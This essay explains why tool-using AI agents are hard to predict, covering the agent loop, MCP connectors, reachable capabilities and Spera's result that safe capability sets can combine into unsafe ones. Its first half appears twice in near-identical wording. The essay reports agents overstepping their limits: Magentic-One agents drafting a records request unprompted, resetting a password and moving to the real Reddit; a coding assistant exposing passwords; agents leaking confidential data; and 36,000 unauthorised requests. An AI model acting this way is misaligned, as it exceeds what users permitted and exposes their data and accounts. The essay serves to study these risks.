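# Why access to tools and outside data makes AI agents hard to anticipate

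## How an agent gets beyond its training data and the user's request

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. Most of its actions are calls to tools outside the model, such as a web search, a code interpreter or an email account. Coding assistants that edit files on a programmer's machine are agents, and so are chat assistants that look things up before they answer. The user describes a task in a sentence or two and gets back an answer, a changed file or a hotel booking. In between, the agent may have read dozens of pages that the user never saw. An agent is harder to anticipate than a plain chatbot because its behaviour depends partly on material that neither its developer nor its user supplied.

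### A model without tools

A model with no tools can draw only on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the text it receives. Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which little or nothing entered its training data. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), treats the model as a statistical function f(x) → ŷ, which turns an input x into an estimated output ŷ and keeps no memory of its own. Information about anything that happened after training has to come in through x.

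A model without tools can't look up tomorrow's train fare. Unless the user pastes it in, the model can only recall what similar tickets used to cost or say that it doesn't know. This limits the model but also makes it fairly easy to reason about. A user who knows the training cutoff and remembers what they typed knows roughly what the answer could be based on, though nobody can list everything in the weights and the product's maker usually adds its own instructions. When the model has tools, the user no longer has even this rough idea of its sources.

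### The loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model, runs the tools and passes the results back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, so one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

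Researchers usually write the loop in notation from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting:

a_t ~ π(a | h_t)

Here t counts the steps, starting from zero. The history h_t is everything the model has in front of it at step t, and a_t is the action at that step, either a tool call or a reply. The policy π gives each possible action a a probability, given the history. The sign ~ means that the system draws its action according to those probabilities, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. Once the agent has acted, something comes back: search results, the contents of a file, an error message. This is the observation o_t, and it joins the history together with the action:

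h_(t+1) = (h_t, a_t, o_t)

In *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), the initial history h_0 contains the task's instructions, its constraints and the descriptions of the available tools. Codex follows the second formula almost literally. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, which Bolin's team wants because the server can then reuse its earlier computation.

The user wrote only part of h_0. In Bolin's example, the user types one line asking for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before that line, Codex places a system message, the tool definitions, standing instructions for the model, a description of file permissions and network access, any further instructions it finds in configuration files, and a note on the current folder. Actions and observations follow the line. When the model reads the README, the file's text becomes part of its input. The user can add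 a message later, but the user's share of the history shrinks as the agent works.

Papers define π differently. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) equates it with the model's internal parameters, whereas *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits it between the base model and a "scaffold" that handles prompting, memory and the routing of tool calls. The second definition is more useful for predicting a product's behavior, because two products can run the same model with different scaffolds and behave differently.

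The model also doesn't always have the full history that h_t represents. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items. One of those items is encrypted, so even a user who has read the whole conversation can't tell exactly what information the model is using from then on.

Uncertainty therefore enters the loop twice, when the system draws a_t and when o_t arrives from a world whose state the agent sees only in part. To predict an agent's third action, a user would have to predict its first two actions and what came back from them. In any agent that keeps its history, an early mistake also stays there, and later actions depend on it. Li and Cai ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of long tool-using tasks and had a stronger model look for errors. It found at least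 one in 79% of runs on the first test and 96% on the second, and the agent later repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps. Those rates are weak evidence about today's best models, which are far larger.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has just mentioned the 9:15 train from Hamburg to Berlin and asks an agent, "What does this train cost tomorrow?" The agent can search the web and open pages, and the product includes today's date in the opening context. The fares below are invented.

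| Part of the loop | What it contains | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| h_0 | The question and the train mentioned earlier | User |
| h_0, continued | Today's date, the tool list, the maker's instructions | Outside: the product |
| a_0 | A search for the route, the departure time and tomorrow's date | Route and time from the user, date from the product, decision to search from the weights |
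| o_0 | A reseller's page with last month's prices; the rail operator's fare page | Outside: the search engine |
| a_1 | A call to open the operator's page | The address from o_0, the preference for the operator from the weights |
| o_1 | €30 for this train only, €85 for any train that day | Outside: the operator |
| a_2 | A reply giving €30, valid on this train only | The price from outside, the choice between the two prices from the weights |

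The fare in the reply came from outside, but the model's weights strongly influenced which fare the agent reported. The agent assumed that the user was one adult, travelling second class, who wanted the cheapest ticket, though the user never said so. If the search had returned only the reseller's page, the agent might have quoted last month's price. If the agent had been able to open the user's account with the railway, it might have found a discount card there and reported a lower fare in answer to the same request.

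### Reading and changing

Every tool call in the train example only read information. If the user had written "get me a ticket", a_2 could have been a purchase. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes tools as both sensors and effectors. One tool might fetch weather data, while another plots the data and saves the chart to the user's storage. The user can ignore a wrong fare returned by a tool that only reads, but the effects of a wrong purchase or a deleted file remain after the conversation ends.

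A tool's name doesn't always show whether it will read data or change it. A code interpreter can read a file or erase it, depending on the code the model writes. Reading can also affect the agent itself, because whatever the tool returns goes into the history and can influence the next action.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector links an agent to an outside service or account, such as someone's calendar, mailbox or company database, so what the agent can reach depends more on the user than it does with web search. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that its documentation compares to a USB-C port, which works with many devices. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced MCP in late 2024. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading the protocol's software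 kits more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory of connectors listed over 950 MCP servers.

An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to AI applications. The application the user sees is the host, which runs a client for each server to maintain the connection. When asked, the server sends a list of its tools, with a name, a description and an input specification for each (a flight search needs an origin, a destination and a date). The host shows this list to the model as part of h_0. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list mid-conversation. He also points out that Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access, but leaves MCP tools to enforce their own safeguards.

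Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are data to read, and prompts, which are ready-made templates for a task. According to Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers*, the user invokes prompts, the application manages resources, and the model decides when to call tools. The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), keeps this division. So by default, the model controls the part of MCP that can act on the world, although an application can add approval dialogs and let the user switch tools off.

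In the documentation's travel example, a user picks a holiday template, enters Barcelona, dates and a budget, and selects a calendar and some records of past trips. The agent searches for flights and, without being asked, checks the weather because it can affect travel plans. It then books a hotel, adds the trip to the calendar and sends an email, asking for approval "where necessary", which the application defines.

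MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties whose content may be untrustworthy. By default, the specification treats an unlabeled tool as destructive, unsafe to repeat and open-world. But the labels are only hints, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in a post about them. A server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files, so the specification tells applications to distrust labels from servers they have no reason to trust. Many servers ship without labels, and applications differ in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults. A firmer option is to withhold the tools that can make changes. GitHub offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of its users have turned on.

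### What user and agent have to tell each other

An agent is transparent to its user to the extent that the user can tell what it can do, what it will do, what it is doing and what it has done. This differs from openness about code or training data, since someone could read every line of a harness and still not know that the agent was about to check the weather in Barcelona.

Users meet an agent with a mental model, a set of working beliefs about how it behaves that they use to predict what it will do. They might believe, rightly or wrongly, that it looks prices up and that it never buys anything without asking. Common ground, by contrast, is shared between two parties. Clark and Brennan used the term for the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people need to communicate. Bansal and colleagues apply it to agents in a more limited sense, to mean that user and agent are aligned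 on the task, the state of things and what is likely to happen. This doesn't imply that the agent understands as a person does. In the train example, common ground would include whose ticket it is and which class it is for.

Their paper, from December 2024, is an early attempt to set out the whole problem. It names twelve challenges and groups them by who has to tell whom what. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user:

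- what it can do
- what it is about to do
- what it is currently doing
- whether it caused side effects
- whether it achieved the goal

Three concern what the user has to convey to the agent: a goal, the preferences it should respect along the way, and what it should do differently next time. The remaining four apply in both directions. The agent should help the user check its behaviour, behave consistently, choose a sensible level of detail, and work out which past interactions matter now.

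Users can find it hard to predict where an agent will get its data, even when they know it can browse the web. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart features from a public dataset about leaves. ChatGPT could browse the web, but it charted simulated data because the tool that ran its code had no internet access. Agents can also be inconsistent. Given the same charting request several times, an agent may fetch the data on one run and generate it from memory on another, which makes it hard for users to form a stable mental model of what it does.

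Telling users more about what an agent does may not help if they get too much detail to follow. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that manages social media accounts reports every draft and schedule change, and the overwhelmed user misses the one notice that mattered, about a post the agent had moved to a sensitive date.

Bansal and colleagues based their list on experience with agents and earlier research, without studying what users believe. Most of their cases are hypothetical, and they don't claim the list is exhaustive. I think it is a good guide to what has to be communicated, but much weaker evidence of how often communication fails.

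## How an agent gets beyond its training data and the user's request

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action until it stops. Most of its actions are calls to tools outside the model, such as a web search, a code interpreter or an email account. Coding assistants that edit files are agents, and so are chat assistants that look things up before they answer. The user describes a task in a sentence or two and gets back an answer, a changed file or a hotel booking. In between, the agent may have read dozens of pages that the user never saw. This makes an agent harder to anticipate than a plain chatbot, because its behaviour depends partly on material that neither its developer nor its user supplied.

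### A model without tools

A model with no tools can draw only on its weights (the billions of numbers set in training) and the text it receives. Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which little or nothing entered its training data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a statistical function f(x) → ŷ, which turns an input x into an estimated output ŷ and keeps no memory of its own. Information about events after training has to come in through x.

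A model without tools can't look up tomorrow's train fare. Unless the user pastes the fare in, the model can only recall what similar tickets used to cost or reply that it doesn't know. This limitation also makes the system fairly easy to reason about, because a user who knows the training cutoff and remembers what they typed has a rough idea of everything the answer could rest on. The idea is only rough because nobody can list what the weights contain, and the product's maker usually adds its own instructions. When the model has tools, the user no longer has even this rough idea.

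### The loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model, runs the tools and passes the results back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

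Researchers usually write the loop in notation from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting:

a_t ~ π(a | h_t)

Here t counts the steps, starting from zero. The history h_t is everything the model has in front of it at step t, and a_t is the action at that step, either a tool call or a reply. The policy π gives each possible action a probability, given the history. The sign ~ means that the system draws its action according to those probabilities, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. Once the agent has acted, something comes back: search results, the contents of a file, an error message. This is the observation o_t, and it joins the history together with the action:

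h_(t+1) = (h_t, a_t, o_t)

In *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), the history starts with h_0, which holds the task's instructions, its constraints and the descriptions of the available tools. The second formula describes Codex almost literally. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, which Bolin's team wants because it lets the server reuse its earlier computation.

The user writes only part of h_0. In Bolin's example, the user types a single line asking for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before that line, Codex adds a system message, the tool definitions, standing instructions for the model, a description of file permissions and network access, any further instructions it finds in configuration files, and a note on the current folder. Actions and observations come after the line. When the model reads the README, for example, the file's text becomes part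 of its input. The user can add a message later, but the user's share of the history shrinks as the agent works.

The notation leaves out some details, including what π stands for. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) equates it with the model's internal parameters, whereas *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) splits it between the base model and a "scaffold" that handles prompting, memory and the routing of tool calls. The split is more useful for predicting a product's behavior, because two products can run the same model and still behave differently.

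The history is also less complete than the formula implies. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the history with a shorter list of items. One of those items is encrypted, so from then on even a user who has read the whole conversation can't tell exactly what information the model is working from.

Uncertainty enters the loop when the system draws a_t and again when o_t arrives from a world whose state the agent sees only in part. To predict an agent's third action, a user would have to predict its first two actions and what came back from them. In any agent that keeps its history, an early mistake also stays in that history, and later actions depend on it. Li and Cai ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of long tool-using tasks and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, look for errors. It found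 at least one in 79% of runs on the first test and 96% on the second, and the agent later repaired only about 19% of its faulty steps. A model of that size is well behind today's best, so these rates don't apply to stronger models.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user mentions the 9:15 train from Hamburg to Berlin and then asks, "What does this train cost tomorrow?" The agent can search the web and open pages, and the product puts today's date into the opening context. The fares below are invented.

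| Part of the loop | What it contains | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| h_0 | The question and the train mentioned earlier | User |
| h_0, continued | Today's date, the tool list, the maker's instructions | Outside: the product |
| a_0 | A search for the route, the departure time and tomorrow's date | Route and time from the user, date from the product, decision to search from the weights |
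| o_0 | A reseller's page with last month's prices; the rail operator's fare page | Outside: the search engine |
| a_1 | A call to open the operator's page | The address from o_0, the preference for the operator from the weights |
| o_1 | €30 for this train only, €85 for any train that day | Outside: the operator |
| a_2 | A reply giving €30, valid on this train only | The price from outside, the choice between the two prices from the weights |

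The fare in the reply came from outside the model, but the model's weights largely determined which fare the agent reported. The agent assumed, without being told, that the user was one adult who wanted the cheapest second-class ticket. If the search had returned only the reseller's page, the agent might have quoted last month's price. If it had been able to open the user's railway account, it might have found a discount card there and reported a lower fare in response to the same request.

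### Reading and changing

Every tool call in the train example only read information. If the user had written "get me a ticket", a_2 could have been a purchase. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2024) describes tools as both sensors and effectors. For example, one tool might fetch weather data, while another plots the data and saves the chart to the user's storage. If a tool that only reads information returns the wrong fare, the user gets a bad answer and can ignore it, but the effects of a wrong purchase or a deleted file remain after the conversation ends.

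A tool's name doesn't always show whether it only reads data or can also change it. A code interpreter can read a file or erase it, depending on the code the model writes. Even reading can influence the agent's next action, because whatever the tool returns goes into the agent's history.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector links an agent to an outside service or account, such as someone's calendar, mailbox or company database. This makes it more personal than a web search, which can serve any user in much the same way. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that its developers compare to a USB-C port, one kind of plug for many devices. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024 (Model Context Protocol blog, November 2025). By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*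 (2026), developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory of connectors listed over 950 MCP servers.

An MCP server is a program that offers a service's functions to AI applications. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the application the user sees, called the host, runs a client for each server to maintain the connection. On request, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the input (a flight search needs an origin, a destination and a date). The host shows these entries to the model, and they become part of h_0. Bolin notes that a server can change its list in the middle of a conversation. He also points out that Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, an environment with limited access, but leaves MCP tools to enforce their own safeguards.

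Besides tools, an MCP server can offer resources, which are data to read, and prompts, which are templates for a task. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* assigns each to a different party. The user invokes prompts, the application manages resources, and the model decides when to call tools. The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), keeps this division. So by default the model controls the part of MCP that can act on the world, although an application can add approval dialogs and let the user switch tools off.

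In the documentation's travel example, a user picks a holiday template, enters Barcelona, dates and a budget, and selects a calendar and some records of past trips. The agent searches for flights and, without being asked, checks the weather because it can affect travel plans. It then books a hotel, adds the trip to the calendar and sends an email. It asks for approval "where necessary", as defined by the application.

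An MCP server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties whose content may be untrustworthy. Where labels are missing, applications are supposed to assume the worst on every count. The protocol's maintainers explain in a post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that they are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete the user's files, so an application has to distrust labels from any server it has no reason to trust. Many servers ship without labels, and applications differ in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults. A firmer option is to withhold tools that can change anything. GitHub offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of users have turned on.

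### What user and agent have to tell each other

An agent is transparent to its user to the extent that the user can tell what it can do, will do, is doing and has done. This differs from openness about code or training data, because someone could read every line of an agent's harness and still not know that the agent was about to check the weather in Barcelona.

Users come to an agent with a mental model, a set of working beliefs about how it behaves that they use to predict it. A user might believe that the agent looks prices up, or that it never buys anything without asking, and either belief could be false. Common ground, by contrast, is shared by two parties. Bansal and colleagues take the idea from Clark and Brennan, who used it for the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people need to communicate. They apply it to agents in a less demanding, operational sense, in which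 user and agent agree on the task, the state of things and what is likely to happen. This doesn't imply that the agent understands as a person does. In the train example, common ground would include whose ticket it is and in which class.

Their paper, from December 2024, is an early attempt to set out the whole problem. They name twelve challenges and group them by who has to tell whom what. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user:

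- what it can do
- what it is about to do
- what it is currently doing
- whether it caused side effects
- whether it achieved the goal

Three challenges concern what the user must tell the agent: its goal, the preferences to respect along the way, and what to do differently next time. The remaining four apply in both directions. The agent should behave consistently, choose a sensible level of detail, work out which past interactions matter now, and help the user check its behaviour.

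Even when an agent can browse the web, users can't assume it will use online data for a given task. Bansal and colleagues show a case in which ChatGPT had to chart features from a public dataset about leaves. It could browse the web, but it charted simulated data because the tool that ran its code had no internet access. An agent may also fetch the data on one run and generate it from memory on another, even when the request is the same, which makes it hard for users to form a stable mental model of what it does.

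The obvious remedy, telling the user more, can overwhelm them with detail. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that manages social media accounts reports every draft and schedule change. The swamped user misses the one notice that mattered, about a post the agent had moved to a sensitive date.

Bansal and colleagues based their list on earlier research and on experience with agents. They didn't study what users believe, most of their cases are hypothetical, and they don't claim the list is exhaustive. It is a good guide to what users and agents have to communicate, but weak evidence of how often they fail to.

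Even an agent that communicated perfectly could not fully tell its user what it was about to do. The agent can announce that it will look up the fare, but its next action, a_1, depends on the result, o_0. In another of the paper's scenarios, a user approves a plan to compare prices at several online shops before the agent discovers that the cheapest one won't ship until next month.

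## What an agent can reach, and why a list of its tools does not settle it

An agent's list of tools is usually short, but the list of things it can do with them is much longer. Nobody writes down that second list, and it changes with the setting in which the agent works. A user who wants to know what an agent might do can still start from the list of tools. That works well enough for the question about the train fare, because the agent can only search the web and open pages.

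### What "can" means

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* separates several things people mean when they say that an AI system can do something. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and their colleagues at Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote it for auditors and regulators who worry about catastrophes, but its terms apply just as well to an agent booking a hotel for a user.

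They start from affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has in its surroundings. An internet connection is an affordance, and so is a mailbox, a folder of files or a stored payment card. With this idea they define three sets of capabilities:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances whatever, including ones it doesn't have.
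- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances at hand.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands.

So every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. A model in cold storage has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but it can't do so until somebody loads it. If a system has the skills to browse the web but no internet connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one.

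Their example of a reachable capability is OpenAI's GPT-4 adding two six-digit numbers. The model might not be able to do this by itself, in which case six-digit addition is outside its contextual capabilities. If it can browse the web, though, it can open a page with a calculator, enter the numbers and read the result. Six-digit addition is then a reachable capability, even if a web browser is the only tool on the list. Current models hardly need help with such sums, but a browser still gives them access to other people's tools, such as contact forms, online shops and sites that run code.

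The border between contextual and reachable is a bit blurry, because the calculator page is available the whole time. Sharkey and colleagues count the sum as reachable because the agent first has to get to the calculator. The exact border matters little to a user, since an agent can cross it mid-task without asking, so the larger set is the one to think about.

New affordances don't change a system's absolute capabilities, but they enlarge the other two sets. Two people using the same model can therefore have agents with very different reach if one of them has connected a mailbox. For the same reason, the framework calls for audits of decisions that widen a system's affordances, as well as audits of new models.

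### Tools that work only under some conditions

A correct list of an agent's tools can still lead to a wrong prediction. In one small case, Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, for a leaf chart. It plotted simulated data because its browser could reach the internet but its code sandbox couldn't. Anyone who saw only the chart could have thought it showed data from real leaves.

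Bansal and colleagues wondered why the agent hadn't used its browser, and had to investigate further to find out that the browser had internet access but the code interpreter did not. A user who knew the complete list of tools, web browsing and a code interpreter, would reasonably have expected a chart of the real data. In Apollo's terms, the system's contextual capabilities included opening a web page but not loading a file from the web into a program. The agent might have been able to make the real chart by reading the numbers in its browser and copying them into the program, but it didn't try.

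One remedy would be a fuller description, such as the "agent card" that Bansal and colleagues consider. It would be modeled on the model cards that AI developers already publish, which are short documents on how they trained a model and what it is for, but it would also set out the conditions under which each tool works. Bansal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all of an agent's capabilities in enough detail, and they point out that the card for GPT-4 alone ran to more than 60 pages. A lighter version would show only which tools and data the agent has access to, but that is the list that failed in the leaf case. Most of the questions they would want a card to answer are about conditions, such as whether the agent can make permanent changes, whether the user can interrupt it without side effects, and whether its code can run with elevated privileges.

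Magentic-One, a Microsoft system from November 2024, had many limits that a user couldn't learn from the words "web browser" and "code". One of its five agents planned the work, and the others browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. According to *Magentic-One* (2024), the browsing agent couldn't hover over items on a page or drag them, which made online maps awkward to use, and the file agent couldn't handle every type of document. The coding agents couldn't run anything that required an API key, the password-like string a program uses to identify itself to an online service.

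Whether an agent uses a tool can also depend on chance. In a hypothetical case from Bansal and colleagues, an agent proves the same theorem twice. The first time, it writes out a proof and stops. The second time, it also runs the proof through a theorem prover, a program that checks each step. The theorem prover was on the agent's tool list both times, so the user cannot tell from the list whether the agent will check its proofs.

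### Tools in combination

If an agent takes six steps and can call any of ten tools at each one, there are 10^6, or one million, possible sequences. An eleventh tool raises the number to about 1.77 million. These figures count only which tool the agent calls, not the input it gives that tool. If each of the ten tools accepted just twenty different inputs, far fewer than a search box accepts, the agent would have 200 possible calls at each step and 200^6, or 64 trillion, possible sequences.

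The user's position is better than these numbers suggest. Many of the sequences have the same result, such as reading the same three pages in a different order, and most of the others make no sense for any task. The user also only needs to foresee the kinds of outcomes that are possible, not the exact sequence. The difficulty is that some outcomes require two tools used together, and a user who thinks about the tools one at a time will miss them.

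A technology executive set up an agent to review his bank accounts every month, and in its first report it posted his balances and biggest expenses to his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. WebWire's press release *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?* attributes the story to Business Insider. The agent could reveal his finances to the staff only because it could both read his bank accounts and post to Slack.

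Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the problem a mathematical form. He describes a system by its capabilities and a list of rules. A rule (S, T) means that once the system has every capability in the set S, it also gains those in T. To find out where a starting set A leads, one applies every rule whose conditions A satisfies, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new turns up:

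C_0 = A

C_(i+1) = C_i plus every T whose S lies entirely inside C_i

The set at the end is the closure of A, written cl(A). It comes close to being a formal version of reachable capabilities.

Spera's running example is a trip to Paris, with twelve capabilities and eight rules. Understanding the user's request unlocks three searches. Those searches don't lead to a booking on their own, because working out the best price also requires the user's profile, which holds past trips, loyalty status and payment methods. Applying his rules to different starting points gives this:

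| Starting capabilities | What the rules add |
|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Flight search, hotel search, visa check |
| User profile | Nothing |
| Both | The three searches, then price optimisation, flight booking, hotel booking, the itinerary, travel insurance, local activities and a discounted package |

The agent has seven of the twelve capabilities, including both bookings, only when it has both starting points. In this example, access to a profile lets an agent that looks up flights buy them too, even though that access looks like permission to read something.

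Let F be the set of things that must not happen, and call a set A safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. Spera proves that A and B can each be safe while A ∪ B is not. His proof needs only three capabilities and one rule, which the executive's agent can illustrate. Let u₁ be reading the bank account, u₂ posting to Slack, and f showing the balances to the staff, where f is in F and the rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}). Then cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe. But cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so {u₁, u₂} is not safe.

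If every rule had a single condition, this could never happen. The closure of A ∪ B would be cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and a user could check the tools one by one. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old, and that security researchers have spent decades studying how people combine harmless rights into a dangerous one. The proof adds a clear explanation of why checking each tool more carefully doesn't help. In this model, any subset of a safe set is also safe, so switching a tool off can never extend what the agent can do.

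Joint conditions are common in practice. Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tool-using tasks, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed two or more capabilities together (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). A program inferred the dependencies for ToolBench, though two people who labelled a sample by hand agreed with each other fairly well. The figure measures how often capabilities depend on one another, not how often the result does harm.

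In a test by Cyberhaven, a data security company, agents running on five models disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, adds that the agents had to turn confidential board papers and internal reports into a public performance report, and that they leaked secrets even though the prompts expressly asked for confidentiality. The 87% rate is no guide to ordinary office work, because every task required both reading secrets and writing for the public, and because Cyberhaven, which designed the test, sells protection against leaks. But the result does suggest that an instruction in the prompt is weak protection when a task requires two abilities that are dangerous together.

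### Code as a tool without a fixed list of actions

A weather tool only fetches the weather, but a code interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, and the model can write a new one for every request. The entry "runs code" on a tool list covers renaming files, sending data to a server, installing more software, deleting a database, and more actions than anyone could list. This also limits methods like Spera's. His closure is easy to compute from a full set of rules, but no such set exists for an agent that writes its own programs.

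Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions, which are the authorisations a system has to use its capabilities through those affordances. The connection to a mailbox is an affordance, and being allowed to send messages from it is a permission. They advise considering every action an affordance could enable, along with its bad consequences, and then using permissions to limit the affordance as far as feasible. Nobody can consider every action a code interpreter could enable, so that leaves limiting its permissions. They recommend the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security under which a program gets only the permissions it needs for its task.

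An agent's code is limited by the rights of the account it runs under, its network access and the credentials it can find, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to prove whom they are acting for. On a programmer's laptop, those limits are often loose. A coding agent there "operates as you", in the words of GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials. It can read the project's files and run commands with whatever rights the user's tokens carry. If a token with full rights has been in a configuration file for six months, the agent may find and use it, whereas a human colleague would probably see that it had nothing to do with the job.

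*Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details about the company's systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The engineer had already signed in to AWS from the command line, so the agent used that login. No list of the agent's tools would have included the company's cloud account.

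A worse case came to light in November 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reported that an AI coding assistant doing a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all of the machine's environment variables and exposed live passwords. Environment variables are named settings that an operating system passes to the programs it runs, and developers often keep passwords and keys in them. The step made some sense as debugging, since a setting missing from a file is often in the environment. But one short command prints all the variables, and whatever a command prints goes into the agent's history, so any passwords among them go in too and can then be copied into a log or a reply. A user who had let the assistant run code for the review had also, without noticing, let it read and expose those passwords.

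These accounts don't show how common such events are. GitGuardian sells products, and Smith's story comes from a deployment by HYPR, which offers a product for the problem he describes. But the mechanism doesn't depend on their claims, because a program that runs under a user's account has that user's rights unless something removes them.

### A request to the government

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agents, lists Magentic-One's intended uses as browsing the web, working with web applications, handling files, and writing and running Python code. This is a fair summary of the system's tools, but during development the agents occasionally tried to recruit people to help them. They tried to post on social media or email textbook authors, and in one case they drafted a freedom-of-information request, a formal demand that a public body release its records.

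Bansal and colleagues describe the last case from the user's side. The user wanted some data from a website, and when the agent couldn't find its way through the site, it began to file the request on its own initiative. This is a fairly sensible way to get data from a government. But a reader of the profile in the index would be unlikely to think of it, even though it requires only the ability to write and to fill in web forms.

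These attempts all failed because, according to *Magentic-One*, the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or the people watching stopped them. Officials received no letter partly because the agents had no account to send one from. With a mailbox connector, the same model following the same reasoning could have sent one in the user's name.

The developers saw other behavior like this. When a configuration error kept the agents from logging in to a test website, they tried so often that the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password. On another occasion, agents noticed that a test site made to resemble Reddit wasn't Reddit and tried to do their work on the real site, until a network restriction stopped them. Agents also accepted websites' terms and conditions without asking anyone, though they correctly refused to solve captchas, the puzzles meant to keep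 programs out.

All this happened in 2024, but the problem persists with today's far more capable models. 商傳媒 reports that in a recent stress test by the startup Trajectory Labs, an agent looking for the solution to a maths problem that didn't exist sent more than 36,000 unauthorised requests to an outside research institute within three hours.

### Reach that changes without the user's doing

A user who works out on Monday what an agent can reach might be wrong by Thursday. An MCP server can change the tools it offers, even in the middle of a conversation, and the company behind a product can add a connector or give the code sandbox an internet connection, which would have changed the outcome of the leaf case. Bansal and colleagues conclude that telling users once what an agent can do is not enough.

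Sharkey and colleagues count the standing prompts and databases around a model as part of the AI system. Changing these, even just the wording of a prompt, can change what the system can do. For instance, a model that cannot mount a cyberattack by itself may gain some ability to do so if its system prompt, the instructions written by its maker, includes the documentation for attack software. The researchers think an edit to the system prompt, which users typically never see, could alter capabilities enough to justify a new audit.

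Spera's model shows why an addition can seem harmless at first. A new rule (S, T) has an immediate effect only if the agent already has everything in S. Otherwise, it has no effect until a later change supplies what is missing. In the Paris example, an agent given only the user's profile can do nothing more with it, so a user who tried the agent out after that change would notice no difference. Once the agent can also interpret requests, it can book flights.

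At work, an administrator may decide what an agent can reach, and can reduce that access as well as extend it. Heaton (2026), in *Who in your business should have an AI coding agent?*, relays a Bloomberg report that Goldman Sachs had restricted Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's coding tools to its engineers. Traders and bankers who had used the tools to monitor clients' trading and model positions lost access, while the "strats", who work between trading and software engineering, kept it. The bank said it weighs productivity and risk management in such decisions, and it hasn't linked this one to any incident.

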